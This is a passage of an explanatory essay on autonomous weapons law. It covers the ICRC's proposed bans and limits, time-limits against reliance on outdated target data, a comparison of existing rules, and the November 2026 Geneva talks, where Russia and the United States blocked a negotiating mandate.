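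The condition in this reply is also unproven so far. The ICRC observes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This observation does not isolate the effect of AI, since commanders may also have ordered more strikes or accepted more harm. Still, it puts the burden of proof on those who promise wars that harm fewer civilians.

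The legal argument against autonomous weapons is that a machine cannot make the judgments the law of war requires, such as whether a person is surrendering or whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Governments including Russia's reply that existing law already governs these weapons. On this view, the law binds the people who plan and order an attack, so an autonomous weapon is lawful if its user can foresee its effects well enough to comply. This reply works for a missile defence system over open water but is weak for a drone that has to recognise surrender, since there is no public evidence that any weapon can do so.

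Responsibility is also in dispute. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does, nobody should use it. The usual reply is that the commander who sent the weapon is responsible, at least for foreseeable errors. If so, a commander who knows that the data are poor has less of an excuse, because the errors are foreseeable.

### The ICRC's proposed limits

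The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it would restrict the types of target, the area and duration of use, the situations in which forces may use them, and the scale of force. It argues that existing law already limits these weapons but leaves some questions about them unresolved.

A weapon that targets only tanks needs less information about what people intend than one that targets people, although it still has to tell tanks from tractors. This is a reason to draw a line between people and objects, even though destroying a tank usually kills its crew.

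Limits on area and duration also protect against outdated data. Suppose an operator checks that a field is empty before launching a drone, and civilians enter the field at random, on average once every two hours. If the drone searches for ten minutes, there is an 8 per cent chance that someone arrives during the search. If it searches for four hours, the chance is 86 per cent. A time limit restricts how long a weapon may rely on an old observation, although it does not measure the quality of the data.

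The rules and proposals treat data differently before and after a weapon enters service.

| Rule | Before fielding | At the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: tests | Measure performance in realistic conditions | No check on data about a particular target |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review | Confirms that monitoring is in place | Monitoring looks for changes in surroundings and data inputs |
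| ARI's certification | Reports training data and known failures | No check |
| ARI's five-second minimum | No check | Gives a person time, but does not measure the data |
| ICRC's proposed limits | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Restrict how far and how long a weapon relies on earlier data |

None of these rules would necessarily have stopped the drone in the hypothetical case from using a four-day-old evacuation record. A rule that applied at the time of use could require a weapon to hold fire when a record passes a set age, when identification equipment stops responding, or when the camera's images differ too much from the training data. Engineers can automate the first two checks fairly easily, but the third is still a research problem. An enemy could exploit any of these checks to keep a weapon from firing, so commanders would need to decide in advance how many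 lost shots to accept for the added safety.

### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC hoped that governments would start negotiating a treaty in November 2026, when parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The convention restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. The ICRC cites as a precedent the protocol that banned blinding lasers before they were widely used. That precedent may not help much, because armed forces expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers.

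Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, says 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate a treaty. Ireland led the group, which proposed 25 days of talks in 2027. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Britain did not back the Irish statement and has argued that existing law is enough.

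The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary standards and national controls, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Le Poidevin reported before the meeting that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. A proposal to negotiate a "protocol" became one for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that phrase, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions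 or restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news reports agree on the outcome.

On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saw a "significant achievement" but acknowledged in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that one could call the glass half empty.

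The experts could still write useful rules about data, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search after its user last checked an area. But because decisions require consensus, Russia or the United States could block any binding version. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Such a treaty could be stricter and come sooner, but it would not bind the major military powers that stayed out.
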